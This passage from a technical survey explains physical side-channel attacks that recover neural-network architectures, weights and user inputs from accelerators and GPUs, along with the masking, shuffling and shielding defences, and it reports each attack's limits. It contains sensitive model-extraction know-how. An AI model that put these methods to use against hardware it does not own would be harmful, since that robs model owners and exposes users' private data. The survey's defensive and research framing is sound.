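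Traces are useful only if the same operation falls at the same point in each. Batina's team had to realign its traces for every neuron it attacked. Li and colleagues had their FPGA signal the start of each computation, and ran it at 1.5 megahertz so that their oscilloscope could keep up. Brosch and colleagues used 1 megahertz, because at higher speeds the capacitors on the supply line smear the current from one clock cycle into the next. An attacker usually can't slow a commercial accelerator this much.

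Those capacitors are also a reason to measure near the chip. The FPGA teams used research boards with a small resistor built into the chip's supply line, and the voltage across it indicates the current. On an ordinary product, the attacker would have to add such a resistor or hold a probe over the chip. A sensor on the power cable picks up a much smoother signal, which is better suited to recovering an architecture than individual weights.

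Finally, the attacker has to know the architecture and, as with AMD's encrypted accelerator, the order in which the chip processes the numbers. Dubey and colleagues treat both as public. If the architecture is not public, the attacker may be able to recover it from the same measurements. Gupta and colleagues identified layers and their settings with over 95 per cent accuracy on NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA, but did not recover the weights.

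### Masking

MaskedNet protects neural networks with masking, the defence that the laser attack on Intel's FPGA defeated. It splits each pixel *x* into two shares, a fresh random number *r* and the difference *x* − *r*, and the adder tree sums the two sets of shares separately. Adding the two totals gives the correct answer, but an attacker who does not know *r* cannot predict either share.

Masking, which hides a value *x* by subtracting a random number *r*, comes from encryption, where numbers wrap around at a fixed limit. In a neural network, *x* − *r* can be negative, so its sign leaks information about *x*. If both numbers run from 0 to 255, the difference is positive about 75 per cent of the time when *x* is in the upper half of the range and about 25 per cent when it is in the lower half. Dubey and colleagues handled the sign bit with special gates designed to draw the same current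 whatever the data, but tests could still detect it after 40,000 traces.

Masking with two shares also has a more basic weakness. Suppose a secret bit is split into two shares and the chip handles both at once. If the secret is 0, the shares are 00 or 11, so either none or two bits are set. If it is 1, the shares are 01 or 10, so exactly one bit is set. The average number of set bits is one in both cases, but the spread differs, and a second-order attack uses this difference. Against MaskedNet, the ordinary attack failed with 100,000 traces, while a second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700. Brosch and colleagues overlooked this result when they wrote in 2026 that nobody had published a higher-order attack on a neural network.

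Later designs fixed the weakness in the sign bit's protection. *BoMaNet* (2020) masks the entire network at the level of single bits, and its circuit showed no first-order leak in up to 2 million traces. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changes the network so that its numbers wrap around as they do in encryption, which reduces the overhead of masking. Accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points on handwritten digits and 0.77 on small photographs. The table compares each design with its unmasked version, using *ModuloNET*'s figures for *BoMaNet*.

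| Design | Logic cells (look-up tables) | Registers | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.7 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| BoMaNet | 5.4 times | 6.8 times | Almost unchanged |
| ModuloNET | 3.1 times | 4.5 times | Almost unchanged |

Masking hardly changes the running times of BoMaNet and ModuloNET because both designs are already slow. They process one neuron at a time and take about 2.9 million clock cycles per image even without masking, whereas the unmasked version of MaskedNet takes 3,192. Masking can also increase energy use significantly. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) cites another masked circuit that needed 64 per cent more area and 5.5 times as much energy.

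The main drawback of masking in software is that it slows the network, by a factor of about two to five in earlier work. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved the performance of a masked binarized network by 42 per cent over earlier software. Most of this research concerns binarized networks, whose multiplications are much simpler to mask than those of ordinary 8-bit networks.

### Shuffling

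With shuffling, the chip performs the multiplications in a new random order on every run. The order does not affect the total, but the attacker no longer knows which weight the chip is using at a given moment. If a multiplication can fall at any of *N* moments, the correlation drops by a factor of about *N*. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so it rises by a factor of about *N*². With 20 possible positions, an attack that needed 1,000 traces would need about 400,000.

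Brosch and colleagues describe shuffling as easier to add than masking and as having less overhead, but it lacks masking's formal security proofs. Shuffling still needs random numbers, and it does not hide how long the activation function takes, so the software must also make that time constant. The shuffling routine can itself leak the order it generates. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) designed a version that resists this leakage.

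*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports that adding shuffling to a masked network hindered a straightforward second-order attack. Masking alone increased the product of the circuit's area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4.

Brosch and colleagues suggest that an accelerator with more than 15 units sharing an input needs neither masking nor shuffling to defend against measurements of total power. Manufacturers add parallel units for speed anyway, but relying on them for protection is risky. The 15-unit limit comes from attacks without a profiling device, and Li's team used such a device to recover the weights of a nine-unit array after the ordinary method had failed. A small probe held over part of the die can also pick up signals from a few units at a time, and researchers have recovered weights from GPUs with electromagnetic probes. Masking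 still helps against such a probe, as does shuffling if the chip does not run all the neurons of a layer at once.

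## Recovering a model's architecture from a power cable, a chip's surface and across a room

Masking and shuffling hide the numbers a chip multiplies, but not how long it spends on each layer or how much power it draws there. This timing and power information is enough to reveal much of a model's architecture, and the sensors can be cheaper and further away than those used to recover weights.

### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

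Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The magnetic field around the cable varies with the current, so the sensor recorded changes in the card's power use, 47,000 times a second. The attacker needs to record only one run of the network and to know the size of the input, but not its contents or the network's output.

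Layers are visible in the recording because software runs a network on a GPU one step at a time. Many cores work together on each step, such as a convolution (which slides a small grid of weights across an image) or an activation function. The next step can't begin until all the cores have finished, so the GPU briefly idles and the current drops sharply between steps. The signal between drops depends on the operation. A convolution takes much longer than an activation function because it involves far more arithmetic, and larger layers also take longer.

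Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, but not on the numbers in it. One reason is that the circuitry between the cable and the chip smooths out brief changes in current. The cable supplies 12 volts and the chip runs on about 1 volt, so regulators on the card convert the voltage, and capacitors near the chip store charge for sudden demands. When the chip needs more current for a billionth of a second, the capacitors supply it and then recharge much more slowly. The current in the cable is therefore close to a running average, in which the small effect of a single weight disappears. The sensor is also slow: a GPU with a 1.5-gigahertz clock goes through about 32,000 cycles between samples. But a faster sensor on the same cable would recover little more detail, because the capacitors have already removed it.

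The team trained a neural network on recordings of 500 known networks to name the step at each moment. Further networks estimated the settings of each layer, also called hyperparameters. The estimates were not exact, but the layers of a working network have to fit together, which allowed the team to correct them. For an ordinary convolution,

*s*_out = ⌊(*s*_in + 2*p* − *k*) / *d*⌋ + 1,

where *s*_in and *s*_out are the widths of the input and output, *k* is the width of the grid, *d* is the distance it moves each time, and *p* is the number of blank pixels added at each edge. The brackets mean rounding down. With *s*_in = 224, *k* = 7, *d* = 2 and *p* = 3, the output is 112 pixels wide, so the next layer must accept an input of that width. A program searched for the whole numbers closest to the estimates that satisfied such rules throughout the network.

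On an NVIDIA Titan V, the method identified the right step for 96.8 per cent of samples and recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. It rarely missed a convolution but often misread short or uncommon steps, such as average pooling. A rebuilt version of ResNet-101, an image classifier with about 100 layers, reached 91.9 per cent accuracy after training on the same data as the original, which reached 91.6 per cent.

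The attacker needs a similar GPU to train the attack on. Training on one GTX 1080 and attacking another in a different computer worked about as well as using the same card for both. When the training data came only from other models of GPU, accuracy ranged from 61 to 94 per cent. The attack works best when the GPU processes many inputs together, typically 64 to 96 images, because a small batch leaves much of the GPU idle. The attack does not handle networks with complicated branches.

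### What a rack or a building gives away

A sensor on the supply to a rack or a building records the combined current of many chips, so the signals from the model layers running on them overlap. Researchers working at this level have tried to identify what kind of work the machines are doing rather than recover an architecture. Much of this research is meant for inspectors, though a thief with access to the same supply could learn the same things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposed power meters as one way to check a data centre's claims about its use of AI chips.

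Two studies show how much can be learned from the supply current of a single GPU, before it mixes with the current of others. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around a GPU's supply cables. Their classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on model families absent from its training data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200 and fitted a detector only to inference and idling. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. When training began in the middle of inference, the alarm typically came three seconds later. The AI model in this study had 168 million weights, far fewer than the models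 a data centre usually trains.

A large training run is visible in a building's total power because its GPUs work in step. They all draw high power while computing, then less while exchanging results, in a cycle that takes about a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that these synchronised swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 GPUs, the shared cycle is 10,000 times as large as on one GPU, but the unrelated fluctuations are only 100 times as large. The combined power therefore shows the training cycle more clearly than one GPU's power would, but obscures anything particular to one chip.

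In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of power readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, which smooth out most of the cycle, detection fell to 32 per cent. No one has tested the method on a real data centre, where equipment between the chips and the meter may smooth the power further. Other regular loads could also trigger false alarms.

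A rival with a slower meter could still learn when a long training run began, paused and ended. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months. When many of them pause, the facility's power can fall towards 20 to 25 per cent within seconds and recover as quickly. The length of the one-second cycle reveals little about the architecture, because it also depends on the batch size, the hardware and how the operator divides the work among chips.

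### Layer by layer on Google's Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU is a small accelerator for running trained models on cameras and other devices, and its internal design is secret. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered model architectures from it with an electromagnetic probe held over the chip. They removed the fan and heat sink but left the package intact. They scanned the surface in 100 squares to find where the signal was strongest. The signal's frequency, 500 megahertz, gave the chip's clock speed.

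A classifier trained in advance, like the one Maia's team used, can perform poorly on architectures missing from its training data. The signal from a layer depends on the size of its input, which depends on every layer before it. Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 possible configurations for a single layer, which gives about 31 million combinations for two layers and about 169 billion for three.

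The team avoided this problem by making its reference signals, called templates, during the attack. The attacker records a trace of the target model, then loads one-layer networks onto the same device, one for each configuration, and records a template from each. A program slides every template along the target's trace and calculates the correlation at each position. The highest value identifies the first layer and where it starts. The attacker keeps that layer fixed, makes 5,528 networks with different second layers, and repeats the process until the trace ends. The number of templates therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, and a 75-layer network takes about 415,000.

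Each layer takes about three hours. At that rate, MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50, with 75 layers each, would take more than nine days, and Inception V3, with 95 layers, would take about 12 days.

Across 18 image-processing models, the average accuracy for all layer settings was 99.91 per cent. It was 100 per cent for 14 of them, including MobileNet V3 and Inception V3, and 99.4 per cent for ResNet-50. The errors were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, the attack found 963 neurons in a layer that had 965.

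These results depend on generous assumptions. The attacker can load models onto the device, choose the inputs, and use a pin on the board that signals the start of each run. The accuracy figures also assume that the attacker correctly guesses how the layers are connected, and 17 of the 18 models have branches. Where branches meet, the trace shows that the chip is adding or joining the outputs of two layers, but not where the second output came from. For additions, the team proposed setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, and watching for a weaker signal. This requires altering the victim's model, which the team left to other kinds of attack, and it did not work for joins. The list of 5,528 configurations is also incomplete, because the only filter counts it includes for convolutions are powers of two. Inception V3 has layers with 80 and 192 filters, so recovering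 it exactly requires a longer list and probably more time.

The attack recovers a model's layer settings but, as the paper states, none of its weights, so someone with only the settings still has to train the network. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, wrongly said that the technique had recreated a stolen model with 99.91 per cent accuracy. It also quoted Kurian's incorrect claim that the team had "effectively made a copy of the AI model". The 99.91 per cent is the share of layer settings that were correct, not how often a copy gives the same answers.

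An attacker can also use the Edge TPU's electromagnetic radiation to recover what a user sends to a model. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed input images from measurements of the chip running several architectures. They first learned how the chip's signals relate to known data, then used a generative neural network to turn measurements into pictures. Edge devices often process sensitive images such as faces, fingerprints and medical scans. However, a generative network can add plausible details, so some of what appears in a sharp picture may not come from the user's image. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses physical measurements to target the prompts and output of language models on small devices.

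### Listening from across the room

The magnetic field around a power cable fades within a short distance, but a GPU also gives off radio waves that travel for metres. Some come from the clock that times its memory, a signal that switches billions of times a second. Reading or writing memory changes the strength of these waves, much as speech changes the strength of an AM radio broadcast. In simplified form,

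received signal = steady wave from the clock × memory activity.

The attacker measures the wave's strength over time, which mainly reflects how busy the memory is, not which numbers pass through it. Each layer reads its inputs and weights and writes its outputs in its own pattern, so the measurements show the sequence of layers.

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues used this effect from 2 metres away, both in the open and through a 16-centimetre drywall partition. They targeted an NVIDIA RTX 2080, whose memory signal appears at 1.7 gigahertz. To meet limits on radio interference, the card keeps varying its clock frequency slightly, which spreads the signal across a band and makes it harder to separate from noise. The team measured this variation on a GPU it controlled, then reversed it in the recordings to concentrate the signal again.

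Liang and colleagues then identified the main layers of two image classifiers by eye. They estimated the layers' settings from how long the layers ran. For one input size, a 3-by-3 convolution lasted about 14,200 samples with 32 filters, 27,500 with 64 and 52,800 with 128. But some configurations took almost the same time, and short layers were hard to tell apart. They described these results as preliminary.

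*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes ModelSpy, a system that automates this work with a neural network. Labelled radio recordings are slow to collect, so the team first trained the network on logs of memory activity from 2,300 architectures. Ordinary GPU software can record and label these logs automatically. The network then needed radio recordings from only 260 more architectures. The receiver fits in a backpack and picks up signals near 5 gigahertz, just below the Wi-Fi channels. It recorded each run in about an eighth of a second.

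The team tested ModelSpy on 260 unseen architectures and five consumer GPUs from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series. The paper's abstract gives 97.6 per cent accuracy and a range of up to 6 metres in the same sentence, but the accuracy figure comes from tests at 1 metre. The table compares ModelSpy with the other attacks, though the percentages are not strictly comparable because each team measured accuracy differently.

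| Attack | Position of the sensor | Target | Layers | Layer settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Millimetres from the power cable | Titan V | 96.8% | 96–97% (convolutions only) |
| Kurian and colleagues | Over the chip | Edge TPU | 99.91%, combined with settings | 99.91%, combined with layers |
| Liang and colleagues | 2 metres | RTX 2080 | Identified by eye | Estimated from duration |
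| Xiao and colleagues | 1 metre | Five GPUs | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5 metres | RTX 3060 Ti | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 7 metres | RTX 3060 Ti | 42.3% | Lower than at 5 metres |

Even at 1 metre, the 97.6 per cent figure overstates how complete the result is. It is the share of moments in a recording that the network labelled correctly, so a long convolution affects it much more than a short layer. Xiao and colleagues also counted the changes needed to correct the recovered list of layers. These averaged 14 per cent of the list's length, and 20 per cent for ResNet-101. For variants of BERT, an early language model, the figure was 9 per cent. Maia's method, applied to the same radio signals, needed changes equal to 49 per cent of the list's length.

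A concrete wall reduced the accuracy for layer settings only from 88.4 to 85.7 per cent, and glass and wood had even less effect. Unfamiliar hardware and software reduced accuracy more. When the team trained ModelSpy on one generation of GPU and used it on the other, it labelled 70.5 per cent of moments correctly. When trained only on models running in the PyTorch software library, it scored 66.9 per cent on models running in another library, TensorFlow. Training on both libraries raised this to 95 per cent.

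These experiments used one GPU in a desktop computer, whereas a large language model may be spread across many accelerators in a rack, each running different layers and radiating at similar frequencies. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas but have not tried it.

### What an architecture is worth

Many companies build on public models, so learning the architecture may reveal only which public model they chose. A language model typically repeats the same block dozens of times, which leaves even less to discover. The architecture is a more valuable secret when a company has spent heavily to find an unusual one.

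Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker who wants the weights, since correlation analysis requires it. *Kraken* (2026) describes an attack that first identifies which public language model a GPU is running. The attacker can download that model's weights and then needs to extract only the small set the owner added in fine-tuning.

The best-tested use of a recovered architecture is in adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a model misreads it. An attacker who can't see inside the target model can design the changes on a substitute, in the hope that they also fool the target. This works better if the two models have similar architectures. Xiao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs. The table gives the share of altered images that fooled the target for each way of choosing the substitute.

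| Target | Group of common architectures | Architecture recovered by ModelSpy | Exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| VGG | 31% | 49% | 49% |
| ResNet-34 | 42% | 64% | 68% |
| ResNet-101 | 41% | 56% | 58% |
| Vision Transformer | 24% | 59% | 59% |

The errors in ModelSpy's reconstruction therefore do little to weaken the attack. But the same experiment suggests that a roughly similar architecture is often enough. Images altered using a ResNet-34 substitute fooled ResNet-101 in 56 per cent of cases, the same rate as images altered using the recovered architecture. An attacker who can test altered images on the target could try one substitute from each well-known family and keep the best, without any physical measurement. Access to similar training data may matter more. Both Xiao's and Maia's teams trained their substitutes on the same public dataset as the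 target, and someone attacking a private model would have to find or collect comparable data.

### Shielding, jamming and disguise

A conducting metal enclosure weakens radio waves much more than a wall does, but only if its openings are small. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so a slot a few centimetres long can let much of the signal out. Xiao and colleagues measured their attack distances from the outer side panel of an ordinary computer case, so such a case is not an adequate shield. Xiao's and Liang's teams both tested their attacks through ordinary walls but not through a purpose-built shield, so their results don't show how much a good one would shorten the range. A shield protects a server from someone in the corridor, but not from someone who owns the device and can remove the shield, as Kurian's team removed the heat sink. It also leaves the current in the supply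 cable unchanged.

Jamming covers the signal with noise. A busy Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the computer reduced ModelSpy's accuracy for layers from 97.1 to 88.4 per cent, but at 2 metres it had almost no effect. The GPU's signal spans at least 5 to 6 gigahertz, so a jammer strong enough to hide all of it would also disrupt nearby Wi-Fi.

Running other work on the GPU at the same time can help protect the model by adding noise to both the power-cable and radio signals. In Maia and colleagues' tests, light background work made little difference, but the attack's accuracy fell below 50 per cent once background work took up 45 to 50 per cent of the GPU. At that level, the owner loses about half of the card's capacity and pays for the extra electricity.

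Smaller batches take less computation and also weaken the signal in the power cable, but they may not protect against an attacker with an antenna. On the RTX 2080, Liang and colleagues found that a single 96-by-96-pixel image produced a signal strong enough for their attack.

The owner can also disguise the network by adding decoy steps whose results the network never uses. When Maia and colleagues did this, their classifier correctly identified every added step, but nothing in the signal marked these steps as decoys, so the recovered architecture was wrong. Decoys add a delay that grows with their number and size. Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations at random points or changing the order of layers from run to run, so that templates no longer line up with the trace, but they tested neither. Random decoys are weaker against an attacker who can record many runs, because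 only the real layers appear in every run. Fixed decoys avoid this problem, but an attacker who recovers the architecture with the decoys included can still train a working, though slower, substitute.

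## Recovering weights from GPUs: BarraCUDA, Kraken and their limits

Recovering a model's weights is much harder on a GPU than on a microcontroller or small accelerator, because each weight contributes far less to the signal. In *Guess My Weight* (2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered a 32-bit weight exactly from 263 traces of a microcontroller running at 7 megahertz, after using 50,000 traces of known weights to learn how the chip leaks. Attacks on GPUs have mostly needed hundreds of thousands or millions of traces, and none has copied a whole trained model.

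### Why GPUs are harder to measure

A GPU splits a layer's computation across hundreds or thousands of threads. The hardware groups them into warps of 32 threads that normally carry out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. Warps run on blocks of circuitry called streaming multiprocessors. In the small GPUs that researchers have attacked, each multiprocessor can issue instructions to four warps in one clock cycle, so even a GPU with a single multiprocessor may update 128 running totals at once, and a trace shows their combined activity.

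The timing of a given multiplication also varies between runs on a GPU, whereas on a microcontroller it stays the same. The GPU's scheduler runs whichever warps are ready, so their order can change, and the clock is not perfectly steady. This variation weakens the correlation in the same way as deliberate shuffling, but it is unintended and covers a narrower range of positions.

### Two Jetson boards

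*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to recover weights from a GPU by physical measurement. The team presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They targeted the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small computers that NVIDIA sells for robots, cameras and similar devices. The Nano's GPU has one multiprocessor and the Orin Nano's has eight. Both ran versions of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, with 16-bit floating-point weights on the Nano and 8-bit integer weights on the Orin Nano.

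The team removed the heat sinks, cooled the boards with a fan and held a small electromagnetic probe near the capacitors that supply the chip. The packages stayed intact, so the attack is non-invasive. The attacker must know the architecture and the inputs.

At each position, a convolution's finished total depends on every weight in its grid, or kernel. Guessing nine 16-bit weights together would mean testing 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. But the GPU builds up the total in steps,

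*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ,

and each partial sum *s*ⱼ replaces the previous one in a register. If the attacker already knows *s*ⱼ₋₁ and the input *x*ⱼ, only the weight *w*ⱼ is missing. The team assumed that weights lie between −5 and 5, which leaves about 35,000 possible 16-bit values to test for each one.

To use this formula, the attacker must know the order in which the GPU adds the products and when each addition happens. Horvath's team found the order by examining the compiled code that NVIDIA's TensorRT produces. To find the timing, the team ran the same architecture on a profiling device with weights it chose. It recorded one set of traces with a certain weight fixed and another with that weight varied at random. The signal depended on that weight wherever the two sets differed statistically. About 30,000 traces, each 400,000 samples long, were enough to locate the first weight.

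The 8-bit version is harder to attack because one instruction on the Orin Nano multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all four products to the total, so the attacker would have to test 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of weights. If three of the inputs are zero, their weights have no effect and only 256 values remain to test. An attacker can arrange this in the first layer by choosing the inputs, but the inputs to deeper layers are the outputs of the layer before, so the attacker can't set them directly. Horvath and colleagues suggested calculating images that would produce zeros in the right places, but did not show that this works.

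| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Lining up the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

Recovering 8-bit weights took about 300,000 traces on average, a tenth of the maximum. Processing 16 images together instead of one raised the number of threads in the first layer 14-fold, but 500,000 traces were still enough, because a small GPU can run only a limited number of threads at once and queues the rest.

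The attacker records the traces only once and uses them for every weight. The recordings are large, since 20 million traces of 400,000 samples would fill 8 terabytes at one byte per sample, but the analysis is the greater burden. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5 million weights, and

5,000,000 × 6 minutes = 30,000,000 minutes,

or about 57 years on one machine. The work divides easily, because the computer can test candidate values and process batches of traces in parallel. A thousand machines would need about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues conclude that copying the full model was beyond their own resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. A language model with 70 billion weights would take about 800,000 years at the same rate, or more than nine months on a million machines.

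These estimates assume that deeper layers are no harder to attack than the first two. The team expected this because the attack requires no assumptions about a layer's inputs. The team's experiments used random weights, however, so they had not tested this on a trained model.

### Predicting the activity of a whole warp

Newer GPUs do most of their neural-network arithmetic in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. In March 2026, a team that included four of the five researchers behind the first attack published *Kraken*, which extended the method to Tensor Cores on the Orin Nano. The team recovered all 288 weights (32 kernels of nine weights each) in the first layer of a network with only two layers.

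The Tensor Core instruction in this experiment combines 16 sets of inputs with weights from eight kernels, so it updates 16 × 8 = 128 running totals. Sixteen of them depend on the same weight. The earlier attack predicted the bit changes in one thread's register and treated everything else as noise. The *Kraken* team predicted all 16 and added them together:

predicted signal = Σ HD(old totalᵢ, new totalᵢ), for *i* = 1 to 16,

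where HD is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change. If the 16 changes vary independently, adding them raises the correlation by a factor of √16 = 4, which in this ideal case cuts the number of traces needed by a factor of 16.

The measured improvement is unclear. The team reports in one sentence that the method needed 300,000 traces on average, and in the next that 100,000 were enough on average. It contrasts the lower figure with the millions in the earlier work. But the earlier attack on 8-bit weights also averaged 300,000 traces on the same type of board. If the higher figure is right, the new method needed no fewer traces than that attack, although its target was harder, with a faster clock and more arithmetic in each instruction.

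A kernel slides across the image, so the GPU uses the same weight at many moments in one run. The team got a clearer gain by combining the signals from two or three of these moments into a single value and comparing it with a combined prediction. Second-order attacks on masking use similar mathematics, but the team used it to get more information from each trace. With three signals combined, one weight stood out after about 10,000 traces. This was a single example, and the number of usable moments depends on the probe's position.

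The attack still relies on chosen inputs. Each total in this network depends on four weights, and the team set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. An attacker who cannot choose the inputs would have to search 4.3 billion combinations of the four weights and would probably need more traces.

### One metre away, through glass

The same study includes an experiment in the far field, where the signal travels as a radio wave and the attacker need not touch the computer. By a common formula, the far field starts at a distance of *R* = 2*D*²/*λ*, where *D* is the size of the radiating part and *λ* is the wavelength. For a die 2.5 centimetres wide and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, *R* is about 1 centimetre, although other parts of the card may also radiate.

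The team targeted an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Meta's language model Llama 3.2 1B. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the GPU with nothing in between, and then 100 centimetres away with the glass side of the computer case in the path. They tuned the receiver to the GPU's core clock. The memory clock gives a stronger signal, but the core clock is closer to the circuits that handle the weights.

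Some facts about the model's use were easy to see. Each generated token appeared as a separate burst of activity, and larger batches took longer. The signal also depended on the weights. In one test at 25 centimetres, the team compared runs with a fixed weight to runs in which that weight varied, and found a statistical difference using 300,000 traces. Such a test proves that information about the weight leaks, but does not recover its value.

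The attempt to recover values was much more limited. The team attacked one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer and assumed it already knew the seven weights before each target. Only 5,106 candidates remained for each target. From 100 centimetres, with 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

If the other seven weights were unknown, the attacker could hold their inputs constant and guess their combined contribution as one 32-bit number. That means testing

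2³² × 5,106 ≈ 22 trillion

combinations for every weight. It is also difficult to hold those inputs constant. A user chooses words, and the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so the user cannot change one number and leave the others alone. The *Kraken* team suggests forcing the values with a laser or attacking the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, whose exact order it had not worked out. It describes the far-field leak as real but not yet practical to exploit.

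### Stealing only the adapter

*Kraken* proposes stealing only the weights added in fine-tuning. This depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small adapter and leaves the public model's weights unchanged.

The saving is large. LoRA represents the change to a big matrix as the product of two thin ones. A square matrix in Llama 3.2 1B with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that its thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, needs

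2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights,

less than 1 per cent as many. At six minutes each, they would take one machine about 137 days. Adapting one such matrix in each of the model's 16 layers would require about 524,000 weights and six years, which 100 machines could reduce to about three weeks.

Companies often merge the adapter into the original weights before deploying the model, so the GPU never processes the thin matrices separately. The attacker can still isolate the adapter's changes by subtracting the public weights from the recovered ones. A change of rank 8 is normally determined by 8 complete rows and 8 complete columns, which is again about 33,000 numbers. However, fine-tuning may change a weight by so little that rounding blurs the difference, and the attacker would need very accurate measurements to see it.

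So far this is only an argument about the resources an attack would need. Kraken did not recover an adapter, and its near-field attacks depend on chosen inputs that an attacker cannot give a language model.

### Why a network is harder to extract than a cipher key

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether these methods could work on whole, trained networks. Three of the eight researchers (Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom) had also worked on both GPU attacks. The team simulated an attacker who sees exactly how many bits change at each step, with no noise, and uses each recovered weight to work out the next.

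| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | – | 16 key bytes | Under 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The figures for the networks apply to a copy that works as well as the original, not an exact one. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are image classifiers of similar size, so the difference between their figures comes mainly from depth. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

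The number of traces required quadruples over three layers from the small classifier to VGG-11. At that rate, ResNet-18 would need about 2 million traces. The team stopped at 200,000 because that run took 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would have cost more than $5,000 to rent. Three networks are too few to predict how many traces a language model with a hundred layers would require, but the results don't suggest that it would be easy.

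One cause is rounding. The simulated networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only 11 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 0.5, and the attacker is trying to tell a weight of 0.5 from the next possible value, about 0.5005.

| Candidate weight | Product with the input | Exact new total | Total after rounding |
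|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.5005 | 0.25024 | 8.25024 | 8.25 |

The same bits change in the register for both candidates, so the attacker cannot use this trace to tell them apart. The attacker has to wait for an input that puts the two totals on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With a total of this size and an input near 0.5, that happens in roughly one run in 32.

Totals tend to grow as the GPU adds more products, and large floating-point numbers are spaced further apart, so neighbouring candidates more often round to the same total. For the first weight in a kernel, only the multiplication can cause such a collision. By the second weight, about half of all inputs gave neighbouring candidates the same total, and for the last weights in long kernels the share approached 100 per cent. Cipher designers prevent this. Changing one bit of an AES key changes about half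 of the bits a few steps later, so even similar keys produce very different signals.

The other cause is that the data become less varied in deeper layers. An image classifier should give the same answer for different photographs of cats, so it gradually discards the differences between them. ReLU also turns many numbers into zeros. A weight deep in the network may therefore be multiplied by only a few distinct inputs, and correlation analysis needs inputs that vary. If a weight's input is always zero, the weight can't be recovered from any number of traces.

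Earlier attacks often used random numbers as inputs, which a trained network reduces to similar values within a few layers. Photographs stayed more varied and gave fewer errors. For each weight, the team also chose the kernel position where the inputs varied most. With a fixed position, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

Random weights were a poor substitute for trained ones in testing the attack. When Qaiss and colleagues drew the small classifier's weights evenly from −5 to 5, as in the first GPU attack, the numbers became too large for the 16-bit format by the fourth layer. With the small starting weights that PyTorch assigns before training, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. It reached much deeper into the trained network, but its error rate still varied with the layer. This contradicted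 the earlier expectation that more layers would not require more traces.

### Exact and approximate copies

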